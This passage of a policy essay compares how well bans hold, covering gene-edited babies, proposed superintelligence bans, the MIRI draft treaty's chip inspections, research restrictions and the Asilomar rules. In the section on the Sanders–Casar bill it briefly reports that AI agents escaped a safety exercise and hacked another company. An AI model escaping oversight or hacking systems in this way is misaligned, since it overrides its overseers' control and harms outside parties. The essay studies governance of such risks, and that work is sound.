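Editing a human embryo takes much less equipment than enriching uranium, and it releases nothing into the air that a distant monitoring station could detect. Even so, the only publicly confirmed gene-edited babies come from one experiment by He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen.

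In June 2017 He Jiankui met the first two of eight couples in which the husband had HIV. A routine procedure would keep the husbands from infecting their children, but He offered to change a gene called CCR5 to try to protect the children from catching the virus later in life. Many scientists thought this was a poor reason to run an unknown risk with a child's DNA.

He Jiankui kept his work secret from the public, but many people knew. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first* (2019) reports that his publicist, Ryan Ferrell, listed about 60 people outside the study who had known about the work or suspected it. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling him why he was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned him about the risk to the child and asked not to be "kept in the loop",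 but others encouraged him.

None of the 60 made it public before the birth. If each had had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all 60 stayed quiet would have been only about 5 percent (0.95^60). Supporters of bans who rely on whistleblowers should find this discouraging. But not all of these people were sure of what they knew, and it wasn't obvious whom an American scientist should tell about an experiment in Shenzhen.

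He Jiankui meant to announce the births himself, once he had a published paper. But in November 2018 Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, found descriptions of the project that He Jiankui had posted in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. Within hours He Jiankui let the Associated Press publish the story it had been preparing, and two days later he told a conference in Hong Kong that a second woman was pregnant.

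#### A rule without a penalty

China's 2003 ethical guidelines had prohibited this kind of experiment. But Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the guidelines specified no charges or sentences. Prosecutors had to use the law against practising medicine without a licence. The court imprisoned He Jiankui, fined him 3 million yuan and sentenced two of his collaborators, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

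Officials in Guangdong province said that He Jiankui had forged ethics papers and had other people take blood tests in place of the couples, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. *Making sense of it all* quotes these findings, but *Science* noted that the officials published no proof. The geneticist George Church doubted that Chinese officials knew as little about the experiment as they claimed.

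China has since made the ban much stronger. In 2020 it added rules on embryo research to its civil code and made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime. Its 2024 guidelines describe any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible and forbid it for now. Zou and colleagues report that no country in a 2020 survey of 96 allowed gene-edited babies, although many had no clear policy.

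It's hard to know whether the stronger law would have stopped He Jiankui. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo doubted that he would have given up just because a committee of scientists had called for a moratorium. She is probably right, but the threat of prison might have deterred him. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said openly that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. According to Zou and colleagues, he has not done so because Russian authorities have not approved it. He is one of the few people we can name who wanted to do this and held back.

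#### Why so few people want it

Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease don't need embryo editing, because they can use IVF to make several embryos and choose one without the disease. Editing would help only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders that put such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. More couples could need editing elsewhere, perhaps 200 in India for one blood disorder and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

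Gene editing may also change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a doctor can safely remove only a few cells to test. A clinic could therefore find nothing wrong and still implant an embryo with damaged DNA. Even a doctor who ignored the law would have to explain that risk to the parents or hide it from them.

Some suppliers also refuse to help. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer and more precise editing methods, told Undark that its licences prohibit using them to change inherited DNA. This restriction matters to a company that wants investors, though it won't stop someone who ignores patents.

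#### The companies testing the restraint

In 2025 Cathy Tie named her first embryo-editing company Manhattan Project. The original Manhattan Project was secret, but Tie's company sought publicity. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". A company in her position must operate openly to raise money, obtain donated embryos and get the law changed.

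The company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed after a dispute between its founders. Bootstrap Bio, which had advertised the prospect of more intelligent children, stopped work in late 2025. Money problems contributed to both closures, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), a group that campaigns against heritable editing. Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, says it will operate only in the United States. According to Business Standard (2025), Preventive, the San Francisco company that has considered the United Arab Emirates, has raised about $30 million. Preventive says it won't begin human trials until it has established that the method is safe.

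At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested going abroad to create gene-edited babies and said that with enough money "you could probably get this done" in one to two years. Three professional organisations for gene and cell therapy estimated that the safety research alone would take much more than a decade, and they called for a ten-year global ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*.

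Berry also told the meeting that editing has little to offer against disease and that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing could do much for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes. But if parents came to believe it could, demand would rise above a dozen births a year, and choosing among a few embryos would be a poorer substitute for editing. The American ban is also easier to remove than it looks, because it is a passage of about 100 words in a spending bill and Congress has to renew it every year.

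So far these companies have tested the ban mostly by lobbying against it. A better test will come if one of them has a method that seems safe and Congress keeps the ban anyway.

### What the three bans had in common

These bans held partly because most of those who might have broken them could get much of what they wanted in another way. Foam makers could buy other gases, and couples could screen their embryos. West Germany and Japan, which wanted safety more than a bomb, had an American promise of protection.

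| | CFC-11 | Nuclear weapons | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal substitute | Other foam gases | An ally's protection, for some states | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| Suppliers | Few large producers | Few sellers of sensitive plants | Many clinics, but restricted licences |
| Physical traces | Gas that spreads worldwide | Large plants and particles of dust | Almost none outside the child |
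| Remaining demand | Small savings for some factories | Strong in a few states | Very small, unless enhancement works |
| Price of being caught | Closure | Sanctions or a lost ally | Prison and a ruined career |

Weak demand probably matters most where detection is poor. A gene-edited child could grow up without anyone but the parents and their doctor knowing, so the ban depends mainly on few people wanting to break it. By contrast, the savings from using CFC-11 tempted some factories to cheat, but the gas escaped into the air, where it could be detected.

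Having only a few suppliers makes a ban easier to enforce only while those suppliers cooperate. After India used a Canadian reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed to restrict their sales. Pakistan got around the restrictions with centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan, one of its scientists, had taken from a Dutch company. Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

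The consequences of being caught also depend on who broke the ban. A government can close a foam factory or imprison a biophysicist, and the Chinese government had good reason to do both once the world was watching. No one can close down a government, so enforcement against a country depends on what it needs from others. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programs because they needed American protection, but North Korea was already managing without it.

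These bans worked fairly well, so they can't show by themselves which of the conditions a ban needs. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a useful comparison. The Soviet Union had a substitute in its thousands of nuclear weapons, but it needed no foreign suppliers and its veto protected it from punishment.

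## Whether a ban on advanced AI could be enforced against hidden projects

Companies train the most powerful AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers can make. Having few suppliers helped enforce the bans on CFCs and nuclear weapons, which gives people who want to ban superintelligence some reason to hope that a ban would work. But AI systems also consist of software and ideas, which are easy to copy and, unlike CFCs, can't be detected by monitoring the air.

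In December 2026 a ban on superintelligence exists only as a public statement, an American bill, a British bill and a draft treaty.

### The proposals

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. The proposed ban is strictly a moratorium, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it. The statement does not specify how governments would enforce it.

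Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their announcement cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September, and Casar the House version the next day.

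The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also impose a moratorium on "advanced" systems, mainly those trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After that, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

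*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's plans, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly break certain provisions. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

Both versions were still in committee when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and Sanders intends to revive his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Even if the new Congress supported the bill, enacting it would require President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber, and his administration has ruled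 out mandatory licensing of new models. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in November that he hopes some Republicans might support it.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further,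 according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it, and they call their numbers guesses. But they designed the treaty for countries that expect one another to cheat, so it is a good test of whether anyone could find a hidden AI project.

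### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries and would be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the Council would set the detailed limits and could revise them as the field changed.

The most basic limits apply to training, which adjusts an AI system's internal numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

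| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, apart from authorised uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing system with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
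| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

In the middle band, a company would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse permission.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, so they limit size instead. They set the threshold slightly below the size of systems that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The American bill's threshold is ten times the draft's.

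The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into declared facilities. An appendix to the draft projects a slower timeline, in which countries would register the smallest of these groups only in the second year. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing AI systems on them.

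An undeclared group of more than 16 such chips would be a violation whatever it was computing, just as any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would have been under the 1946 plan. Inspectors would have a harder job inside the declared facilities, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden successor. They would use cameras, measure power use and rerun some computations to check that the operator had declared them honestly. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished system does.

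The coalition would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. It would also restrict research that could make powerful AI easier to build.

A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. In 1946, Baruch wanted to abolish a similar veto over punishments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, has a better rule: a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and giving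 them everything the technical body learns.

Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, a country could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. It would not need the Council's permission, and the other members would have promised not to retaliate.

China or the United States seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres. The threat would be more credible against a weaker country, but it might not work. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but concede that precedents show only that governments can do such things, not that they work. A government that lost a data centre to an air strike might hide the next one, as Iraq hid its nuclear work after losing the Osirak reactor.

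The draft would also let countries keep their chips, so a government that openly abandoned the treaty could begin a forbidden project quickly. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a government might need ten years or more to rebuild. The draft accepts the shorter warning in order to keep the benefits of existing AI. The consultants of 1946 made much the same choice when they proposed putting plutonium plants in many countries.

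### What inspectors and intelligence agencies could see

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. A site that size needs a substation, high-voltage lines and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and its waste heat shows up in thermal images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 such chips. Governments would depend more on sales records, interviews, police work and informants to find smaller sites.

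The table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds and how hard the authors think each group would be to find. Reaching the American bill's threshold would take ten times as long as reaching the draft's.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the draft's ban (10^24) | Time to reach the American threshold (10^25) | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
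| 100,000 | About 3 hours | About 28 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | 12 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | Difficult |

The last column is the authors' judgement, and they report no trial in which anyone searched for hidden chips. They want a ban, which may make them optimistic, although they are frank about the smaller groups.

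By one estimate, a project with between 100 and 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run within weeks or months and might escape notice. With 2025 methods, though, a run just over the limit would only produce a system like those many companies already had. A run 100 times larger would take more than three years on 1,000 chips. For now, a project trying to get far ahead of existing AI would need enough chips to attract attention.

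#### Chips and the people who sell them

The supply of chips gives governments a second way to find a project. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them, and two or three companies make most of the special memory they use. Officials could go through several years of sales records and ask each buyer where its chips are now. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate a treaty, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One proposal is to make a similar arrangement for AI.

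But the records have large gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Even 100,000 of these chips, assembled in one place, could complete a forbidden training run in three hours. A cluster that large would be visible, but smaller ones would be harder to trace. China is also developing its own chip industry, so other countries would need Chinese cooperation or good intelligence to count the chips it produces.

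#### People who might talk

By one estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced systems. An intelligence agency could keep track of that many well-known people. If many of them left their jobs at once and stopped publishing, foreign governments might suspect a secret project, as Soviet physicists did during the Second World War when research on nuclear fission disappeared from American journals.

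Some of those people might also report the project. Under the draft, whistleblowers could use confidential channels, governments would offer them and their families asylum, and employers could not enforce contracts that forbade reporting. The people who kept quiet about He Jiankui's experiment had no obvious place to report it, and the draft would provide one. It could do much less to help an engineer who works on a closed military base and has relatives nearby.

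#### Narrowing the search

If inspectors can make only 20 challenge inspections a year, intelligence about which sites to inspect matters more than the right to inspect them. Suppose a country has 200 suspicious sites, and one of them holds a hidden project. If inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it within a year. If intelligence narrows the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 percent. Domestic police could visit many more sites, which would help against a private group but not if the government were running the project.

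The draft would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring, on the expectation that armies and intelligence agencies will resist inspection of their own data centres. This concession may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it leaves a gap, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably use that kind of site.

### Why a hidden project may become harder to find

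Data centres expose hidden projects only while powerful AI needs many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 16 in about six years.

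Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed to about a seventh, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance might come with little warning.

The technical body could lower its limits to keep up, but then inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

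Many developers also publish the weights of their systems, so anyone can download them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 systems had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of them were freely available. A committee of British MPs heard in 2026 that some models cannot reliably be recalled once they have been widely copied, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

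The draft would therefore let people keep running these systems and limit only how much further they train them. But somebody who starts with a downloaded system can skip the most expensive and visible part of the work. Even a small hidden group with sixteen H100s could exceed the limit on further training after about ten weeks.

A system that can do AI research is a bigger problem. The treaty would let people run existing systems, and they could use a capable one to find the better methods the treaty is meant to prevent. In August 2025, the paper said that existing AI did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a major concern. It warned that if such capable systems appeared before a ban, inspectors would have to check what people used AI for as well as whether they were training it, which would be much more intrusive.

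There are signs that this is starting. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. The tasks may leave out things that slow down real research, but the finding weakens an assumption the draft depends on.

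### Forbidding research

If better methods would eventually make any limit on chips ineffective, a lasting ban also has to slow research into them. The draft would prohibit or control research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

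The restriction could be useful even if it were imperfect. If it slowed progress so that the computing needed fell by two-thirds every three years instead of every year, the drop from 10^24 to 10^22 operations would take more than 12 years instead of four.

But research is much harder to police than chips, because developing a new algorithm doesn't require an electrical substation. Officials would have to interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research. The consultants of 1946 disliked having inspectors keep track of scientists, even though those inspectors could also have looked for mines and reactors.

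Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some research would probably continue under a ban. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that "maybe some people start an underground network for sharing research results". They expect police and intelligence agencies to track down such networks, as they would people trying to enrich uranium in a garage. The comparison makes this job look easier than it is, since enriching uranium requires uranium and equipment, while a researcher may need only a computer and a few correspondents.

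They guess that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. They give no evidence for the figure, and the number of people left undeterred depends on how many might otherwise do the research. If 0.1 percent carried on, that would be about 5 of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, or 70 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Among everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, a group Scher and colleagues put in the millions or tens of millions, it could be 10,000 people or more.

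Most researchers who kept working in secret would achieve very little without salaries, colleagues or large computers on which to test their ideas. A method that works on a small system may fail on a large one, so an underground researcher might not know whether she had found something important. Yudkowsky and Soares are surely right that the field would slow down a lot. But they also write that AI might be only one breakthrough away from being able to build smarter AI. If so, slowing the field by 99 percent might still not be enough, because one of the remaining researchers could find that breakthrough.

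The ban would be harder to enforce against a government, because satellites and sales records would not reveal a small state institute that did only theoretical work.

A research ban would also be legally doubtful in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a rule violates freedom of speech. Restrictions on AI research would affect many more people, including academics with no interest in superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as unavoidable.

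### Moving abroad and going into hiding

The American and British bills would mainly affect work in their own countries. The British one, published in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, aims to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the United Kingdom". The main danger of a national ban is that development would shift to other countries, since a company could move its researchers abroad and foreign competitors could continue openly.

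Critics of the American bill warn that it would let other countries, particularly China, overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues largely agree with the premise, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, though it might take much longer to reach superintelligence. Negotiators could achieve little in six months, to judge by the talks on atomic energy, which lasted more than three years and failed.

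Sanders and Casar answer that their bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The United States has some power to do this, because American companies design most AI chips and could sell fewer of them abroad. Browne likewise hopes a British ban would start a coalition. A domestic ban might also convince other governments that the country asking them to stop was serious. But if they still refused, the United States would have given up its lead and reduced the danger very little.

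If most countries with advanced chips joined an international ban, a company would have few places to go, and anyone determined to continue would have to hide. Scher and colleagues think that even the United States and China together would gain only a couple of years if other countries ignored their agreement, so the draft agreement they propose provides for sanctions and force against countries that stay outside.

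A government could hide an advanced AI project more easily than a company could, because a company would need customers and would have to keep thousands of chips secret from its own state. Scher and colleagues think there are probably no large secret government AI facilities yet, but they expect that to change as governments recognise what superintelligence could do for them.

Governments may also suspect projects that don't exist. If China can't tell whether the Pentagon's data centres are training a new system, it has a reason to start its own project. The consultants of 1946 feared the same would happen with reactors. Inspections that only sometimes catch cheats could still be valuable if they reassured honest governments. The exemptions for military sites are therefore a weakness even if nobody is using them to cheat.

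### Whether the law would ban AI that already exists

The law has to define forbidden AI before police can look for it. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill would prohibit superintelligence and any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess such a system. One of the six listed traits is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

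Schlangen quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can evade restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' account, the leading companies' current systems would be illegal. He adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, although Casar pointed to it when asked how a narrower ban would work.

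This is a strong objection to the wording. Supporters could reply that they want to ban some existing systems because a law that waits for superintelligence would come too late. But if so, they should tell voters that the ban covers more than a hypothetical future machine. The rule on possession would also be difficult to enforce if a freely available system had one of the listed traits. Everyone who had downloaded a copy might then be breaking the law, and the police would have to search many computers that nobody had meant to hide.

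The British bill instead defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the definition would cover a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities. A current chatbot is less likely to meet that definition. But people might not know whether a new system met it until someone had built and tested it, so prevention would depend largely on the bill's separate powers to restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to superintelligence.

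Limits on computing are much clearer, since an engineer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. They are also cruder. The draft's limit would stop a company from training a harmless general chatbot like those that already exist, yet might allow a small but dangerous system trained with a clever new method. The clear limit is still better for finding hidden projects, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure a system's intelligence from outside a building.

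### Whether the danger justifies the cost

A ban would have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues list several: people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. The committee of British MPs used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The draft would not prevent all of that growth, because companies could still use existing systems and develop specialised ones.

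The treaty's powers to monitor computers and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. The paper argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is coming soon, but someone who thinks it is a long way off will see the surveillance as a harm with no near-term danger to justify it.

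Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry.

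A danger need not be certain to justify great expense, but the value of a ban depends on how much it reduces the danger, and therefore on how well it holds. Suppose open development carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a treaty has an even chance of lasting until people can build superintelligence safely. If the treaty fails, a hidden project builds superintelligence first. If that project is no riskier than open development, the treaty cuts the overall risk from 10 percent to 5. If secrecy makes the project twice as risky, the overall risk is still 10 percent, and the world gains only a delay for the expense of the ban.

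## When oversight works better than prohibition

Governments can license dangerous work instead of banning it. A ban that halves a danger may look worthwhile compared with having no rules, but to choose between a ban and licensing, a government has to estimate how much danger each would leave.

Suppose unregulated open work carries a danger of 100, and the same work done in secret is twice as dangerous. If a ban leaves a tenth of the work continuing in secret, the remaining danger is 20. Suppose instead that the government licenses the work under safety rules that remove 90 percent of its danger, but 5 percent of developers evade the rules and work in secret. The licensed work leaves a danger of 9.5 and the evaders add 10, for a total of 19.5. The two policies are about equally safe, but licensing is the better choice because people also keep the benefits of the technology.

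Other invented numbers give very different answers:

| Work that survives a ban | Danger that safety rules remove | Danger left under a ban | Danger left under licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 20 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 57.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 100 | 19.5 |

The ban is much better than licensing if safety rules remove only half the danger. But if half the work goes underground, the ban is as dangerous as having no rules, and licensing is much better.

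### What each kind of rule needs

Licensing therefore works well when the rules make lawful work much safer and few developers evade them. Five conditions help:

1. A safe form of the activity exists, so an inspector has something to approve.
2. Developers gain more from lawful work than they would from hiding.
3. Inspectors can tell dangerous steps from harmless ones.
4. The overseers understand the technology as well as the people they oversee.
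5. Warning of trouble comes early enough for somebody to act on it.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets tests for atomic control that include early warning and the promise of lawful benefits. It also requires competent overseers, which is partly why it proposes that the Atomic Development Authority run reactors itself.

Prohibition works better than oversight when the technology has no safe form to license and when its lawful uses are few or easy to replace. It also works better when any activity involving the technology leaves a trace, because inspectors then only have to find a site, not work out what it is for.

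### How geneticists replaced a moratorium with rules

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can make human cells in a dish cancerous, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the altered bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and insisted that the experiment stop (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz and her supervisor, Paul Berg, gave it up.

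Other scientists soon made such experiments much easier. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on adding genes from animal viruses. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that one company selling the necessary enzymes enclosed a printed notice telling customers not to use them for these experiments, and that Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the work. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people.

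In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. Some of the scientists didn't want to call any experiment hazardous, in case the moratorium became permanent. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it.

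Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Examples of the precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, and no eating or smoking in the laboratory |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure and microbes that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
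| High | Airlocks, showers on the way out, and filters or incinerators for exhaust air |

Even in the safest laboratories then available, scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous germs, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of altered microbes that could make something harmful.

Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed adding a second barrier by breeding microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought this could make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". If a microbe has a 1 in 100 chance of getting out of the building and a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving outside, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000, provided the two are independent.

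Containment also let the geneticists assess the hazard through small experiments behind barriers and adjust the rules to what they found. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, asking how anyone could learn the real hazard "without taking a minimum of risk". Opponents of geoengineering research had no good answer to the same question.

#### Why scientists stayed inside the rules

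In mid-1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar statement. It had no legal power to regulate anyone. The guidelines bound only its own staff and those it funded, but a university biologist who ignored them could lose the grants that paid for her laboratory.

Private companies also followed the guidelines, voluntarily according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). But they had a commercial reason too, because a company that broke them might have been unable to sell its products. Peterson writes that the health secretary told the Food and Drug Administration to announce it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

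Most scientists also got most of what they wanted. The moratorium lasted about two years, and then the great majority of experiments could go ahead. It might not have held much longer. The NIH's director recalled a warning in 1976 that scientists were "close to mutiny". Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears were unlikely to come true, and the NIH relaxed the rules. People have less reason to cheat when they expect new evidence to loosen a rule. The scientists also feared that Congress would impose something worse, and *Pathogen Security* credits them with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first.

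Even so, some researchers broke the rules and kept quiet about it. Yi reports that in early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. The NIH had not yet certified the plasmid, but Ullrich mistakenly thought that approval was enough. His colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer in another laboratory there wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Secret rule-breaking can therefore happen under oversight as well as under bans, although this case involved one laboratory and a few weeks of work.

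Genentech, co-founded by Herbert Boyer of the same university, found a lawful way around the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene would have required the highest level of containment, so Genentech hired chemists to build an artificial version. The guidelines didn't cover it because they mainly concerned unknown fragments of natural DNA. An artificial gene contains no unknown fragments, so the company avoided the hazard as well as the rule, though other loopholes may leave the hazard in place.

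Peterson reports that work resumed in 1976 without any escapes from laboratories. This is good evidence that scientists will follow graded rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would have contained a plague, because the organisms turned out to be far less dangerous than feared. The rules also did nothing to stop a government from misusing the science. Some Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the Soviet Union adopted no guidelines and was then building up Biopreparat, its secret germ weapons organisation.

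#### The complaint that scientists were regulating themselves

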